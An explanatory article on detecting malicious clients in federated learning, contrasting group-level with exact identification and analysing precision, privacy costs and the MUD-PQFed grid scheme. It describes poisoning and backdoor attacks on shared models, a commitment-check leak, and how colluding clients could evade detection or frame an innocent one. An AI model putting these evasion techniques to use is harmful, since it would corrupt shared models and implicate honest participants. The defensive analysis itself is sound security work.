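# Group-level and exact identification of malicious clients in federated learning, and the case for punishing only the exact attackers

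## What is the difference between finding the group and finding the client?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold, without collecting the data in one place. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which may be hospitals, companies or phones. In the common example of hospitals, each has too few records to train a good model alone, and the records are too sensitive to pool.

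Training runs in rounds. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DisAgg*, describe the usual sequence. The server sends the current model to a set of clients. Each client trains it for a few steps on its own data and returns an update, which is the new parameters minus the old ones. The server applies the sum of the updates to the old model and sends out the result in the next round. (Many systems instead use an average, weighted by how much data each client has.) The number of clients varies widely. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, imagine training a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard by drawing ten thousand phones per round out of ten million. In cross-silo federated learning, a moderate number of known institutions take part in every round.

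The server never sees the training data, so a client can poison the shared model by sending harmful updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes data poisoning, where a client trains on mislabelled examples, from model poisoning, where it alters the update directly. Some attackers want to ruin the model altogether, while others want it to make one kind of error, such as labelling dogs as cats, and otherwise work normally.

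A single client can do this damage by changing a small share of the parameters. In *MUD-PQFed*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 24,330 parameters, each of which could only be −1, 0 or 1. When one client added 50 to each of 600 parameters, the shared model's accuracy dropped sharply, and the drop was larger with fewer other clients to dilute the change. Five clients out of 25 that sent random but permitted values for the same number of parameters did no visible harm.

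### Why the server receives only a sum

The obvious defence is to inspect each update before using it, but this would expose users' data. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in the keyboard case, a typical network has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word. Anyone who can read a phone's update can therefore list the words its owner typed recently. But the training step needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation protocols give the server the sum of several updates without revealing any individual update. The sum can show that one or more users typed a given word, but not which users.

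The simplest version uses random numbers that cancel. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each have an update that is a single whole number from 0 to 5. (A real update has thousands or millions of numbers, and the clients treat each one the same way.) All arithmetic is modulo 100, so 112 becomes 12 and −95 becomes 5. Each pair of hospitals privately agrees on a random number, or mask, between 0 and 99. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 61, and B and C on 38. In each pair, the hospital earlier in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

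| Hospital | True update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 20 + 61 | 84 |
| B | 5 | − 20 + 38 | 23 |
| C | 4 | − 61 − 38 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 112, which becomes 12 |

The server adds the three messages and gets 12, the true total. It can't work out A's 3 from the 84 alone, because it has neither of A's masks.

Now suppose that C submits 40 instead of 4. Its message becomes 41 and the total becomes 48. Three honest hospitals cannot exceed 15 between them, so the server's operator knows that at least one of them broke the rules. The operator cannot tell which one from the messages, which are 84, 23 and 41. They would be the same if C had honestly submitted 4, A had submitted 39, and the masks had been 10, 35 and 28. They would also be the same if B had submitted 41 and the masks had been 30, 51 and 12. The hospitals drew their masks at random, so each set is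 equally likely, and the masks that protect the hospitals' privacy also leave nothing in the messages to make C more suspect than A or B.

A total within the permitted range does not prove that any client is honest either. If C had sent 6, one more than the rules allow, the total would have been 14, which is still within the range. Ma and colleagues make the same point with 100 clients whose parameters must be 0 or 1. Any total from 0 to 100 is permitted, so an attacker can pick a parameter that most clients set to 0 and send a value well above 1 without pushing the total out of range.

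Protocols in practical use are more elaborate. Pairs of clients generate long masks from short shared keys, and a recovery step handles phones that lose their connection and leave other clients' masks uncancelled. These additions don't help identify who is to blame. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) states that its protocol does not check whether inputs lie within any bounds. If the result is obviously malformed, the paper suggests running the round again with different clients. A client that merely doubled its real values would be hard to notice. Clients can also send malformed messages to make the protocol itself fail. The paper calls the problem of assigning blame for this "subtle" and leaves it to future work.

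### Two kinds of finding

Ma and colleagues distinguish coarse-grained identification, which locates the misbehaviour in a particular group of clients, from fine-grained (or exact) identification, which identifies the individual malicious clients.

Suppose the server checks the summed update of four clients and concludes that the group contains an attacker. That coarse-grained finding fits fifteen combinations of guilty and innocent members: any one of the four, any two, any three, or all of them. A fine-grained finding has to settle on one of the fifteen. In the hospital example, the server's coarse-grained finding covered every client, so it didn't help locate an attacker.

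Smaller groups leave fewer suspects but give each client less privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues let the operator adjust the group size. With groups of one, the server sees every client's update, while a single group of all clients gives them full secure aggregation but makes identification impossible. In between, the server receives sums over fewer clients, which hide each member less well. Both *FedGT* and *MUD-PQFed* put each client into several overlapping groups and infer which clients are malicious from the pattern of groups that fail.

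Other papers on malicious clients use "coarse" and "fine" differently. *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, a 2025 conference paper by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, uses them for two stages of clustering. The coarse stage links the clients' models into a tree by similarity, cuts the longest link, and flags the tighter of the two resulting clusters as suspicious, on the theory that attackers with a shared goal send similar models. The fine stage runs a different clustering algorithm, which looks for dense regions. Both stages compare individual clients' models, so the server must be able to see them.

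*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses "fine-grained" to mean sorting clients into more types: normal clients, unreliable ones with poor data, and malicious ones with targeted or untargeted aims. Its method, MUD-HoG, has a similar name to MUD-PQFed, but it too works from each client's own updates over many rounds. Neither paper uses the distinction between coarse and fine to separate a group from its members.

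### How often the name is wrong

Exact identification names individual clients, but it can name the wrong ones. Three rates are needed to judge its accuracy. The true positive rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of malicious clients that the method flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign clients that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious.

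In one test, Ma and colleagues used 16 clients, two of them malicious and placed in different groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Benign | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The true positive rate is 2 out of 2, or 100%, and the false positive rate is 2 out of 14, or about 14%. Precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%, which means half of the flagged clients were innocent. The paper reports the true and false positive rates but not the precision, which a flagged client would care about most.

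Precision also depends on how common attackers are. A detector might catch every attacker and wrongly flag 5% of benign clients. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers, it flags those 20 and 4 benign clients, for a precision of 83%. If only one is an attacker, it flags that one and about 5 benign clients, and precision falls to about 17%. An operator who expects attacks to be rare should therefore worry about even small false positive rates.

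Overall accuracy, the share of all clients that a method classifies correctly, can be quite misleading here. *FedLAW*, a detection method from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), reached an accuracy of 0.940 in one setting where 10% of clients were malicious, but a detector that flagged nobody would have scored 0.90. Combined with FedLAW's recall of 0.7, this accuracy means that out of every 100 clients it caught 7 attackers, missed 3, and flagged 3 benign clients.

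Definitions of the false-alarm rate also vary. Xhemrishi and colleagues divide the number of false alarms by the total number of clients, not just the benign ones. The two false alarms in the table would then give a rate of 12.5% instead of 14%.

An operator who treats a coarse-grained finding as fine-grained will flag every client in the group. If the group has four clients and one is an attacker, the true positive rate for that group is 100%, but precision is 25% because the other three clients are honest.

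Removing secure aggregation would not make it reliable to identify individual attackers either. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) considers a server that tests each client's model and rejects those with abnormally low accuracy. In one image-classification experiment, 28 of 100 participants submitted a model with only 10% accuracy at least once. Benign clients often submit such models because some of them hold many images of one kind and hardly any of another. The server could always trace a bad update to the client that sent it, but that client would often have followed the protocol.

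### What the operator wants to do with the finding

How much this distinction matters depends on what the operator wants to do after detecting misbehaviour. The operator may want to clean the model, keep the attacker out of later rounds, or punish whoever was responsible, and these aims require different degrees of certainty about who is at fault.

An operator who only wants to remove the harm from the model needs a reasonable suspicion about a group, not the identity of the malicious client. Ma and colleagues note that, for this purpose, it is enough to check whether each group's sum lies in a normal range and discard the groups that fail. The innocent members of those groups lose their contribution to that round, but federated learning already copes with clients that drop out or respond too slowly, so the model usually survives the loss.

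Keeping the attacker out is a decision about future rounds, so it has to attach to a client that would otherwise return. Mistakes are more expensive here because the model loses the client's data for as long as the exclusion lasts. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a cheap camera that takes blurry pictures but captures kinds of object that no other client sees. They would give such a client less weight and exclude only the malicious ones. Still, a missed attacker and a wrongly excluded client both cost the operator in the same currency, the quality of the model, and the operator can trade one against the other. A name that is probably right may be good enough. (A hospital that loses access to the shared model will experience exclusion as a penalty whatever the operator intended, and for that hospital "probably right" is less comforting.)

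Imposing a loss, such as a fine, a forfeited deposit or a withheld reward, is different because it does not by itself repair the model, and a mistake harms a client that did nothing wrong. The operator needs to identify individual clients with high precision and have some idea of why the update was harmful. Xhemrishi and colleagues count a client as malicious whether its hardware has malfunctioned or an adversary has corrupted it, and none of the rates above can separate the two cases. Ma and colleagues prefer fine-grained identification because clients may face penalties, and a group may include benign clients.

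The setup with 16 clients shows that a protocol can protect the model without identifying attackers precisely enough to punish them. With two attackers in different groups, the protocol discarded half of everything the clients had submitted, and the model was as accurate as it would have been without an attack. If the operator had then fined the four flagged clients, two of those fined would have been innocent.

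## What can a server do when it knows only the group?

A server that cannot identify the malicious member of a group can still keep the attack out of the model by excluding the whole group. At the start of a round, the server randomly divides the clients into separate groups. Each group runs secure aggregation, so the server receives one sum per group. It tests each sum, discards those that fail, and updates the model with the rest.

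The server must also discard the honest members' updates, because it cannot remove the attacker's update from the sum. This is true even when the server knows who the attacker is. Ma and colleagues identify individual clients but still delete every group sum to which those clients contributed. The other members could repeat the aggregation without the suspect, but if they sent the same updates as before, the server could subtract the new sum from the old one and recover the suspect's update. An innocent suspect would then lose its privacy and be excluded from the round.

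### Testing a group's sum

The simplest test is a range check, which catches large illegal values but, as the hospital example showed, can miss small ones. When Ma and colleagues had an attacker add only 6 to each of 140 parameters, their protocol did not find the attacker in the first 20 rounds, but the model's accuracy barely fell. This is reassuring about attackers who want to ruin the model with illegal values, but a range check cannot catch a client that trains on mislabelled examples and sends only permitted values.

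A distance test compares each group's sum with the current model or with the other groups' sums, and treats distant sums as suspicious. It works best against attacks that have to be large. For example, when a server averages 1,000 updates, a lone attacker that wants to replace the model with its own must multiply its change by about 1,000 to offset the averaging.

The server can also measure how well the model performs with a group's contribution. Xhemrishi and colleagues give the server a validation set of 100 labelled images for this. The test can catch a group whose sum has an ordinary size but makes the model misclassify one kind of image, if the server has examples of that kind and checks each label separately.

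Larger groups make an attack harder to detect. Suppose the honest clients' values of a parameter vary independently with standard deviation σ, and an attacker shifts its own value by *a*. The sum over *n* clients varies by about σ√*n* without any attack, so the shift is *a*/(σ√*n*) times the normal variation. This ratio is half of *a*/σ in a group of 4 and a tenth of *a*/σ in a group of 100.

### Schemes that work with groups

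*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents the method that Xhemrishi and colleagues consider closest to their own. The method targets backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs the attacker chooses, such as by labelling green cars as birds.

The clients form small groups at the bottom of a tree. The server and the clients both supply random numbers that determine the groups, so neither side can choose them. Clients also don't learn the full membership of their group. If they did, colluding attackers could adjust their updates until every group's sum looked equally abnormal. Extra masks between the groups hide the low-order bits of each sum, so the server sees only the high-order bits, which are enough to reveal an enormously scaled-up update.

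The server then measures how far each group's result lies from the current model and takes the standard deviation of these distances. If the standard deviation is well above that of recent rounds, the server replaces the farthest group's result with the current model, which sets that distance to zero, and recalculates the standard deviation. Suppose five groups have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If the recent average was 0.5 and the server tolerates 1.2 times that, the limit is 0.6. Replacing the fifth group's result lowers the standard deviation to 0.4, which is below the limit, so the server stops.

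Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients in 27 groups. Against attacks late in training, the server detected every attack, and the groups it flagged contained nearly all the attackers. Its false positive rate was 0% in most settings, but that rate counts only benign groups, so it omits honest clients who share a group with an attacker. If five attackers were in five different groups of about 37 clients each, flagging those groups would also flag about 180 honest clients. The reported rate would still be 0%, while the rate counted by client would be about 18%.

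The method also fails when attackers outnumber groups, because the server then replaces most of the results with the old model and training stalls. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attackers fail too, since they wanted a working model with a backdoor in it. But an attacker who only wanted to stop the training would succeed, and in this setup 28 clients out of 1,000 might be enough.

Some newer designs use much smaller groups. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) reshuffles the clients every round into clusters of, for example, four or five. It uses a quantum form of secure aggregation, in which the members of a cluster add up their values through a shared entangled state. Large entangled states are too fragile for current hardware, so the clusters would have to be small even without attackers. The server compares the clusters' sums by distance or direction and rejects the outliers. It can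 reuse rules designed for individual updates, such as Krum, which keeps the updates closest to the majority. When applied to clusters, these rules need most clusters to be free of attackers, which is a stronger requirement than most clients being honest.

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two servers. It combines group-wise filtering with a credit score based on how far contributions deviate, and adds rewards and penalties over successive rounds. They tested it with up to 30% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they report 97.15% accuracy under attack, while ordinary averaging fell to 9.39%, no better than guessing. The overhead was 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round.

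With that many attackers, dropping failed groups would not be enough by itself. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, about 84% of random groups of five contain at least one of them, so the server would have to discard most of the updates in every round.

### A hundred clients, five of them malicious

Even a small number of attackers can cost the server many honest clients. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious, the server deals everyone into ten random groups of ten, and its test never makes a mistake. A group is clean if all ten members come from the 95 benign clients. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the chance that a given group contains an attacker is

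1 − C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 41.6%.

On average, then, the server drops 41.6 of the 100 clients. Five of these are the attackers and 36.6 are benign, which is about 38.6% of all benign clients. Precision is 5 out of 41.6, or 12%. In about a third of rounds, the five attackers are in five different groups, so the server drops half of all clients.

The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

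| Clients per group | Groups | Chance that a group contains an attacker | Benign clients dropped, on average | Share of benign clients dropped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 23.0% | 18.0 | 19.0% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 41.6% | 36.6 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 68.1% | 63.1 | 66.4% | 7.3% |

These losses come entirely from honest clients sharing a group with an attacker, so a more accurate test would not reduce them. Even with groups of two, the smallest size that hides anything, precision would be only about 51%.

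Groups of 20 also undermine tests that compare groups with one another. In more than 90% of rounds, at least three of the five groups contain an attacker, so a rule that trusts the majority may well reject the clean groups. In about 4% of rounds, every group contains an attacker, and a perfect test would reject all five, leaving the server with no updates to use.

### Why smaller groups weaken privacy

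The table is strong evidence for using small groups, but a sum over fewer clients reveals more about each of them. In the keyboard example, a sum over five phones would narrow the source of a typed word to five people instead of 10,000. Small groups are also more vulnerable to collusion. In a group of five, four members who gave the server their own updates would expose the fifth member's update, whereas in a group of 20 it would take 19.

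Lost connections can also expose a client, because if all but one member of a group drop out, the group's "sum" is the remaining client's update. *Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Quantization in Federated Learning* (2020) puts this probability at 7.2 in ten million for groups of eight, when each client has a 10% chance of dropping out. For groups of five, the same calculation gives 4.5 in ten thousand. Over 100 rounds with 20 groups of five, the chance of exposing at least one client is about 59%. A protocol can prevent this by withholding the sum when too few clients remain, but the server then loses that group's contribution.

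Zhang and colleagues try to compensate for small groups by revealing fewer bits of each sum. Under their formula, the range of values that must stay hidden is nearly eight times as wide for a group of 5 as for a group of 37. The server then has less to test, so some of the benefit of the smaller group disappears. (Their claim that this leaks no more than the global model does rests on matching two upper bounds on probabilities, which is weaker than showing that an observer learns equally little in both cases.)

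The checking can also leak information. In LSFL, an earlier scheme with two servers, each client splits its update into two noisy parts and sends one to each server. To look for outliers, one server then tells the other how each client's part differs from the overall average. Herath and colleagues show that a single dishonest client can expose everyone's updates by giving the receiving server the part it sent to the other server. The receiving server can then work out the average, then every other client's missing part, and finally each client's update.

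### When the lost clients hold rare data

Whether an operator can safely drop whole groups depends on how important the honest clients in them are to the model. Ma and colleagues concede that dropping groups is enough for a clean model. They base this on a comparison with stragglers, the slow clients that training can already do without in some rounds.

Their experiments test this argument under favourable conditions. They divided the training images evenly and at random, so every client had a similar mix and any client could stand in for another. Each client also belonged to two overlapping groups. In the 16-client test, only 2 of the 14 benign clients lost both copies of their update. With separate groups of four, two attackers in different groups would have caused six benign clients to be removed altogether.

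Suppose one of the 100 clients in the earlier example has the only images of a rare skin disease. If the server forms new groups of ten every round and its test is perfect, this client shares a group with an attacker in 38.6% of rounds. It contributes in the other 61%, so the model still learns the disease, but more slowly. The comparison with stragglers is valid in this case, but not if the server keeps the same groups throughout, as Ma and colleagues do. A client grouped with an attacker that misbehaves in every round would then never contribute.

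Real tests also make mistakes, which affect some clients more than others. A straggler usually misses a round for reasons unrelated to its data, such as a slow connection, whereas a client with unusual data may fail a distance test because of that data. Reshuffling doesn't help, because this client makes each new group it joins look suspicious, and the nine other clients in the group lose their contributions too.

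Validation sets have a related weakness because they can miss rare classes. In the skin-image dataset that Xhemrishi and colleagues used, the rarest classes each make up about 1% of the images. A random validation set of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a class that rare, and a group then gets no credit for learning to recognise it. Range checks are fairer in this respect, since an honest client's values stay within the permitted range however unusual its data is.

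Xhemrishi and colleagues' results give some idea of the harm done by losing such clients, though their method uses overlapping groups and excludes flagged clients for the rest of training, which is harsher than dropping a group for one round. They divided the skin images among 15 clients according to the imaging system that produced them, so the clients' data differed considerably. Four malicious clients labelled melanomas as harmless moles. One variant of the method, which tended to remove too many clients on these data, reduced the share of melanomas misclassified as moles from 34% to 20%. But it also reduced balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, to 56.2%. Balanced accuracy would have been 61.7% with only the attackers removed and 61.5% with no clients removed.

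The same variant lost less accuracy when clients were interchangeable. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs, again with four attackers, it was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than removing only the attackers, compared with 5.5 points on the skin images. The skin results varied a good deal between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Removing some honest clients may improve balanced accuracy. When none of the 15 clients was malicious, the same variant raised balanced accuracy from 61.9% to 62.7% in one run and lowered it from 63.3% to 60.7% in another. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute the gains to removing honest clients whose lopsided data had been hurting the model.

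## How can overlapping groups point to one client?

If every client belongs to only one group, a failed test makes all the members of that group equally suspect. A second set of groups that cuts across the first can tell them apart. Suppose the server places 16 clients on a grid and treats each row and each column as a group:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
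| Row 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Row 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Each client contributes its update to two sums, and any two clients share at most one group. If client 0 submits harmful values, row 0 and column 0 fail. Together these groups have seven members, but only client 0 belongs to both. With rows alone, the server would have four suspects.

MUD-PQFed, the protocol for which Ma and colleagues drew the distinction between coarse-grained and exact identification, uses this arrangement.

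### From electricity meters to federated learning

Laboratories use similar grids to run fewer medical tests. *Improvement of Sensitivity of Pooling Strategies for COVID-19* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which a laboratory mixes the samples in each row and each column of a plate, tests the mixtures, and looks for samples whose row and column mixtures both test positive.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Probabilistic Range Validation* (Dekker and Erkin, 2021) applies this kind of grid to masked sums. One of its examples is a smart meter whose owner tampers with it to under-report the household's electricity use. An earlier protocol, APED, put meters into different pairs over successive rounds and identified defective meters from the pairs that failed. But it needed a trusted third party to set up the pairs and keys, and it didn't suit meters that send bad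 values only some of the time. Dekker and Erkin removed the third party and had the server record failed groups from one round to the next.

The test compares each group's sum with the range that honest members could produce. If every reading should lie between 5 and 15, a group of four should total between 20 and 60. A client that sends 16 will almost never push the total above 60, because the other three would have to total at least 45. A client that sends more than 45 will always push it above 60. For values in between, detection depends on what the others send. If honest readings average 10, a client that sends 30 pushes each of its groups out of range a little less than half the time. On average, it takes about three rounds for both its row and its column to fail at least once.

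Ma and colleagues brought this test to federated learning. Ordinary updates have no natural limits, but many systems quantize them, rounding each parameter to one of a few values to save bandwidth. If each parameter must be −1, 0 or 1, a group of four should produce a total between −4 and 4, and the server can check whether it does.

### Masks, commitments and three checks

MUD-PQFed assigns clients to the grid when they register and keeps the same grid throughout training. In general, *dⁿ* clients form an *n*-dimensional grid, which the paper calls a hypermesh, with *d* positions along each dimension. Each client belongs to *n* groups of *d* clients. The 16-client example has *d* = 4 and *n* = 2.

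As in the hospital example, each pair of clients in a group shares random numbers that cancel in the total. A client's mask for a group is the sum of the random numbers it adds and subtracts there, so the masks in a group sum to zero. Each client adds its row mask to one copy of its update and its column mask to another, then sends both copies to the server.

A dishonest client might try to send a harmful update to its row and a normal one to its column. To prevent this, each client also commits to each mask by sending a value that ties the client to the mask without revealing it. For a mask *s*, this commitment is *gˢ*, where *g* is a public number. Real systems use arithmetic that makes it infeasible to recover a random *s* from *gˢ*, but small numbers are enough to show how the checks work.

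Let *g* be 2, and suppose the four clients in row 0 have the masks 3, −1, −4 and 2. Their commitments are 8, 1/2, 1/16 and 4. The server then runs three checks.

1. It multiplies the commitments in each group. Multiplying powers of *g* adds their exponents, so the product is 1 if the masks sum to zero, as it is here. If the product is anything else, the server marks the group as failed.
2. It checks that each client used the same update in all its groups. Suppose client 0's value is 1, its row mask is 3 and its column mask is 5. It sends 4 to the row and 6 to the column, with commitments of 8 and 32. The server computes 2⁴/8 = 2 and 2⁶/32 = 2, which match. If they did not match, the server would mark all of client 0's groups as failed.
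3. It adds up the masked values in each group. The masks cancel, and the server marks the group as failed if the total is outside the permitted range.

The server flags a client when all *n* of its groups have failed.

The second check creates a privacy problem. To compare the copies, the server computes *g* to the power of the client's actual value. If clients commit to each parameter separately, as the formulas imply, the server can compare the result with *g*⁻¹, *g*⁰ and *g*¹ and read the parameter. In the example, the server gets 2 and learns that client 0's value was 1. The difficulty of reversing *gˢ* protects a random mask, but not a value with only three possibilities. Dekker and Erkin's protocol has the same weakness when readings come from a small range, and their privacy argument covers the masks but not this calculation. A server willing to use this leak would not need the grid,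 because it could read every client's update. Commitments that include extra randomness could close the leak, but the second check would then need another way to compare the copies. The grid doesn't depend on this form of commitment, so its accuracy is worth examining separately.

### How attackers implicate innocent clients

The grid becomes ambiguous when there is a second attacker. Suppose clients 0 and 5 are both malicious. Rows 0 and 1 fail, and so do columns 0 and 1. These groups cross at clients 0, 1, 4 and 5, so the server flags all four. Client 1 is innocent but shares a row with client 0 and a column with client 5, while client 4 shares a column with client 0 and a row with client 5. This is why two innocent clients were flagged in the earlier 16-client test. If the server had tested only the rows, it would have flagged six innocent clients.

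More generally, suppose *k* attackers are all in different rows and columns of a *d*-by-*d* grid. Then *k* rows and *k* columns fail, and they cross at *k*² clients. Only *k* of these are attackers, so the server falsely flags *k*² − *k* benign clients. With 16 clients, the numbers are:

| Attackers | Clients flagged | Benign clients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 of 15 | 100% |
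| 2 | 4 | 2 of 14 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 6 of 13 | 33% |
| 4 | 16 | 12 of 12 | 25% |

With four attackers, every group fails and the grid does no better than separate rows.

Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in medical testing, where *x* infected people can produce up to *x*² suspect samples. The laboratory resolves it by testing each suspect individually, which secure aggregation prevents in federated learning.

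Attackers who share a group cause fewer honest clients to be flagged. If clients 0 and 1 are malicious, row 0 fails along with columns 0 and 1. These groups cross only at clients 0 and 1, so the server flags nobody else. *Structure-aware combinatorial group testing* (2022) reports more generally that one round of tests on a grid identifies all the positives exactly if they lie in a single row or column.

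With randomly placed attackers, a grid performs between these extremes. In the earlier example of 100 clients, five of them malicious, with groups of ten and a perfect test, separate groups implicated 36.6 benign clients on average. On a ten-by-ten grid, a benign client comes under suspicion only if its row and its column each contain an attacker, which happens with probability 12.9%. The server then flags 12.3 benign clients on average. Precision rises from 12% to 29%, but most of the flagged clients are still benign.

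### What the theorem guarantees

Ma and colleagues prove that their protocol flags no benign clients if there are fewer than *n* attackers, or exactly *n* with at least two of them in the same group. This extends a theorem by Dekker and Erkin, which covers only fewer than *n* attackers.

The server flags a benign client only if all *n* of its groups fail. Two clients can share at most one group, so a single attacker can cause only one of those failures. Flagging a benign client therefore takes at least *n* attackers, each sharing a different group with it. No two of these attackers can share a group with each other, so the guarantee still holds for *n* attackers if any two of them share a group. On a two-dimensional grid, where *n* is 2, the guarantee covers any single attacker but covers pairs only if they share a group.

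The theorem also states that the protocol always catches every attacker, but the proof covers only false flags. A malicious client can avoid being flagged by making only one of its groups fail. Suppose client 0 uses a false mask with a matching commitment in row 0 and behaves normally in column 0. The first check fails row 0 but passes column 0, and the second check finds the same update in both copies, so the server has no grounds to flag client 0. The server discards the row's sum, which protects the model but also loses three other clients' contributions to that row.

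Two attackers can use this trick to frame an innocent client. If client 0 spoils only row 0 and client 5 spoils only column 1, only those two groups fail. They cross at client 1, so the server flags client 1 and misses both attackers. This is worse than flagging innocent clients alongside guilty ones, but it doesn't violate the guarantee against false flags, which does not cover two attackers in different groups. Ma and colleagues tested only clients that submit out-of-range values, so their results don't cover this case.

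Attackers in the same group can also avoid being identified if their changes cancel out. If client 0 adds 50 to a parameter and client 1 subtracts 50 from the same parameter, row 0's total looks normal while both clients' columns fail. The server can discard the two columns, but it doesn't flag any client.

Dekker and Erkin's rules can also produce false flags when a client fails to submit its values. The server marks all of that client's groups as failed, so a household that loses its connection looks like an attacker. The disconnected client also counts toward the number of attackers the guarantee covers, since it and one real attacker can implicate two other clients just as two attackers would. Dekker and Erkin suggest that the server could wait until a client has missed several rounds. Xhemrishi and colleagues instead use a decoder that allows for errors in the group tests.

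### How well it identified attackers in tests

Ma and colleagues tested detection on the handwritten-digit classifier described earlier. Attackers added between 20 and 30 to each of 600 parameters. The protocol caught every attacker in all the grids they report, and it flagged no benign clients when there was one attacker or when at least two attackers shared a group. The results were less consistent when all the attackers were in different groups:

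| Grid | Clients | Attackers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 2 | 28.60% (2 of 7) |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 2 | 14.29% (2 of 14) |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 2 | 8.69% (2 of 23) |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 2 | 3.23% (2 of 62) |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 3 | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | 2 or 3 | 0% |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 2 or 3 | 0% |

The fall in the false positive rate from 28.6% to 3.23% makes larger two-dimensional grids look more accurate than they are. The server flags two innocent clients at every grid size, and the rate falls only because there are more benign clients to divide by. Precision stays at 50%. This error is also more likely in larger grids, because the chance that two randomly placed attackers are in different rows and columns is (*d* − 1)/(*d* + 1), which rises from 50% with 9 clients to 78% with 64.

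The perfect true positive rate is also unsurprising, because the attacks were so large. The smallest tampered value in these tests was 19, produced by adding 20 to an original value of −1. In a group of eight, the other seven clients can lower the total by at most 7, to 12, which is still above the permitted maximum of 8. A strict range check could not have missed an attack this large in any of the groups tested. The honest clients' values can hide much smaller changes, but those did little or no damage to the model in the tests.

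### What a third dimension buys

In a three-dimensional grid, each client belongs to three groups, and the server flags a client only if all three fail. Two attackers can therefore never implicate a benign client, but three can. For example, if clients 100, 010 and 001 are malicious (each digit gives a position along one dimension), each of client 000's three groups contains an attacker, so the server flags client 000 too.

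This explains the 20% false positive rate with eight clients. In a 2 × 2 × 2 grid, three attackers in different groups always implicate one benign client in this way. In larger grids, whether this happens depends on where the attackers are. With 27 clients, about one in six placements of three attackers in different groups would implicate a benign client, and with 64 clients, about one in fifteen would. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the table's zeros for three attackers, which reflect the placements that Ma and colleagues happened to test.

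A third dimension still helps a great deal when there are more attackers. The table below compares ways of grouping 64 clients when five randomly placed clients are malicious and every group that contains an attacker fails. One option adds diagonal groups to the rows and columns, as Chen and colleagues do with pools in a laboratory grid. Each diagonal wraps around at the edge, so it has as many members as a row.

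| Arrangement | Group size | Groups per client | Independent sums the server learns | Benign clients flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 8 | 1 | 8 | 26.9 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 2 | 15 | 10.9 |
| 8 × 8 grid with diagonals | 8 | 3 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 3 | 37 | 0.4 |

Moving from the 8 × 8 grid to the three-dimensional grid raises precision from about 31% to 93%, but weakens privacy. Dekker and Erkin show that a grid of *dⁿ* clients gives the server *dⁿ* − (*d* − 1)*ⁿ* independent equations about the clients' values. Even without the commitment problem, the server learns 37 independent sums about the 64 clients, up from 15 with the 8 × 8 grid. The groups are also half the size, which makes collusion easier.

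Diagonals are a compromise that keeps the groups at eight and, like a third dimension, prevents any two attackers from implicating a benign client. In the 16-client example, clients 0 and 5 lie on the same diagonal, while the benign clients 1 and 4 lie on two others. Those two diagonals pass the test, which clears clients 1 and 4.

Clients also send more data when they belong to more groups, because each client submits a masked update and a commitment for each of its *n* groups. MUD-PQFed therefore sends about 2*n* times as much data as plain quantized training. With two dimensions, Ma and colleagues measured increases from 15.6 to 62.6 kilobytes per round when parameters had three possible values, and from 26 to 104.2 kilobytes when they had two. A third dimension would raise the multiple from four to six.

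These figures may well be too low for a secure version. Dekker and Erkin allow 33 bytes per commitment. If each client committed separately to all 24,330 parameters of the digit classifier, the commitments for two groups would take about 1.6 megabytes. Ma and colleagues still expect their method to add much less overhead than homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data but can increase the amount of communication by a factor of hundreds.

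### Why the server still deletes whole groups

MUD-PQFed identifies individual clients, but the server can't subtract their updates from a group's sum, so it deletes the whole sum. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that deleting only the attacker's values would be better.

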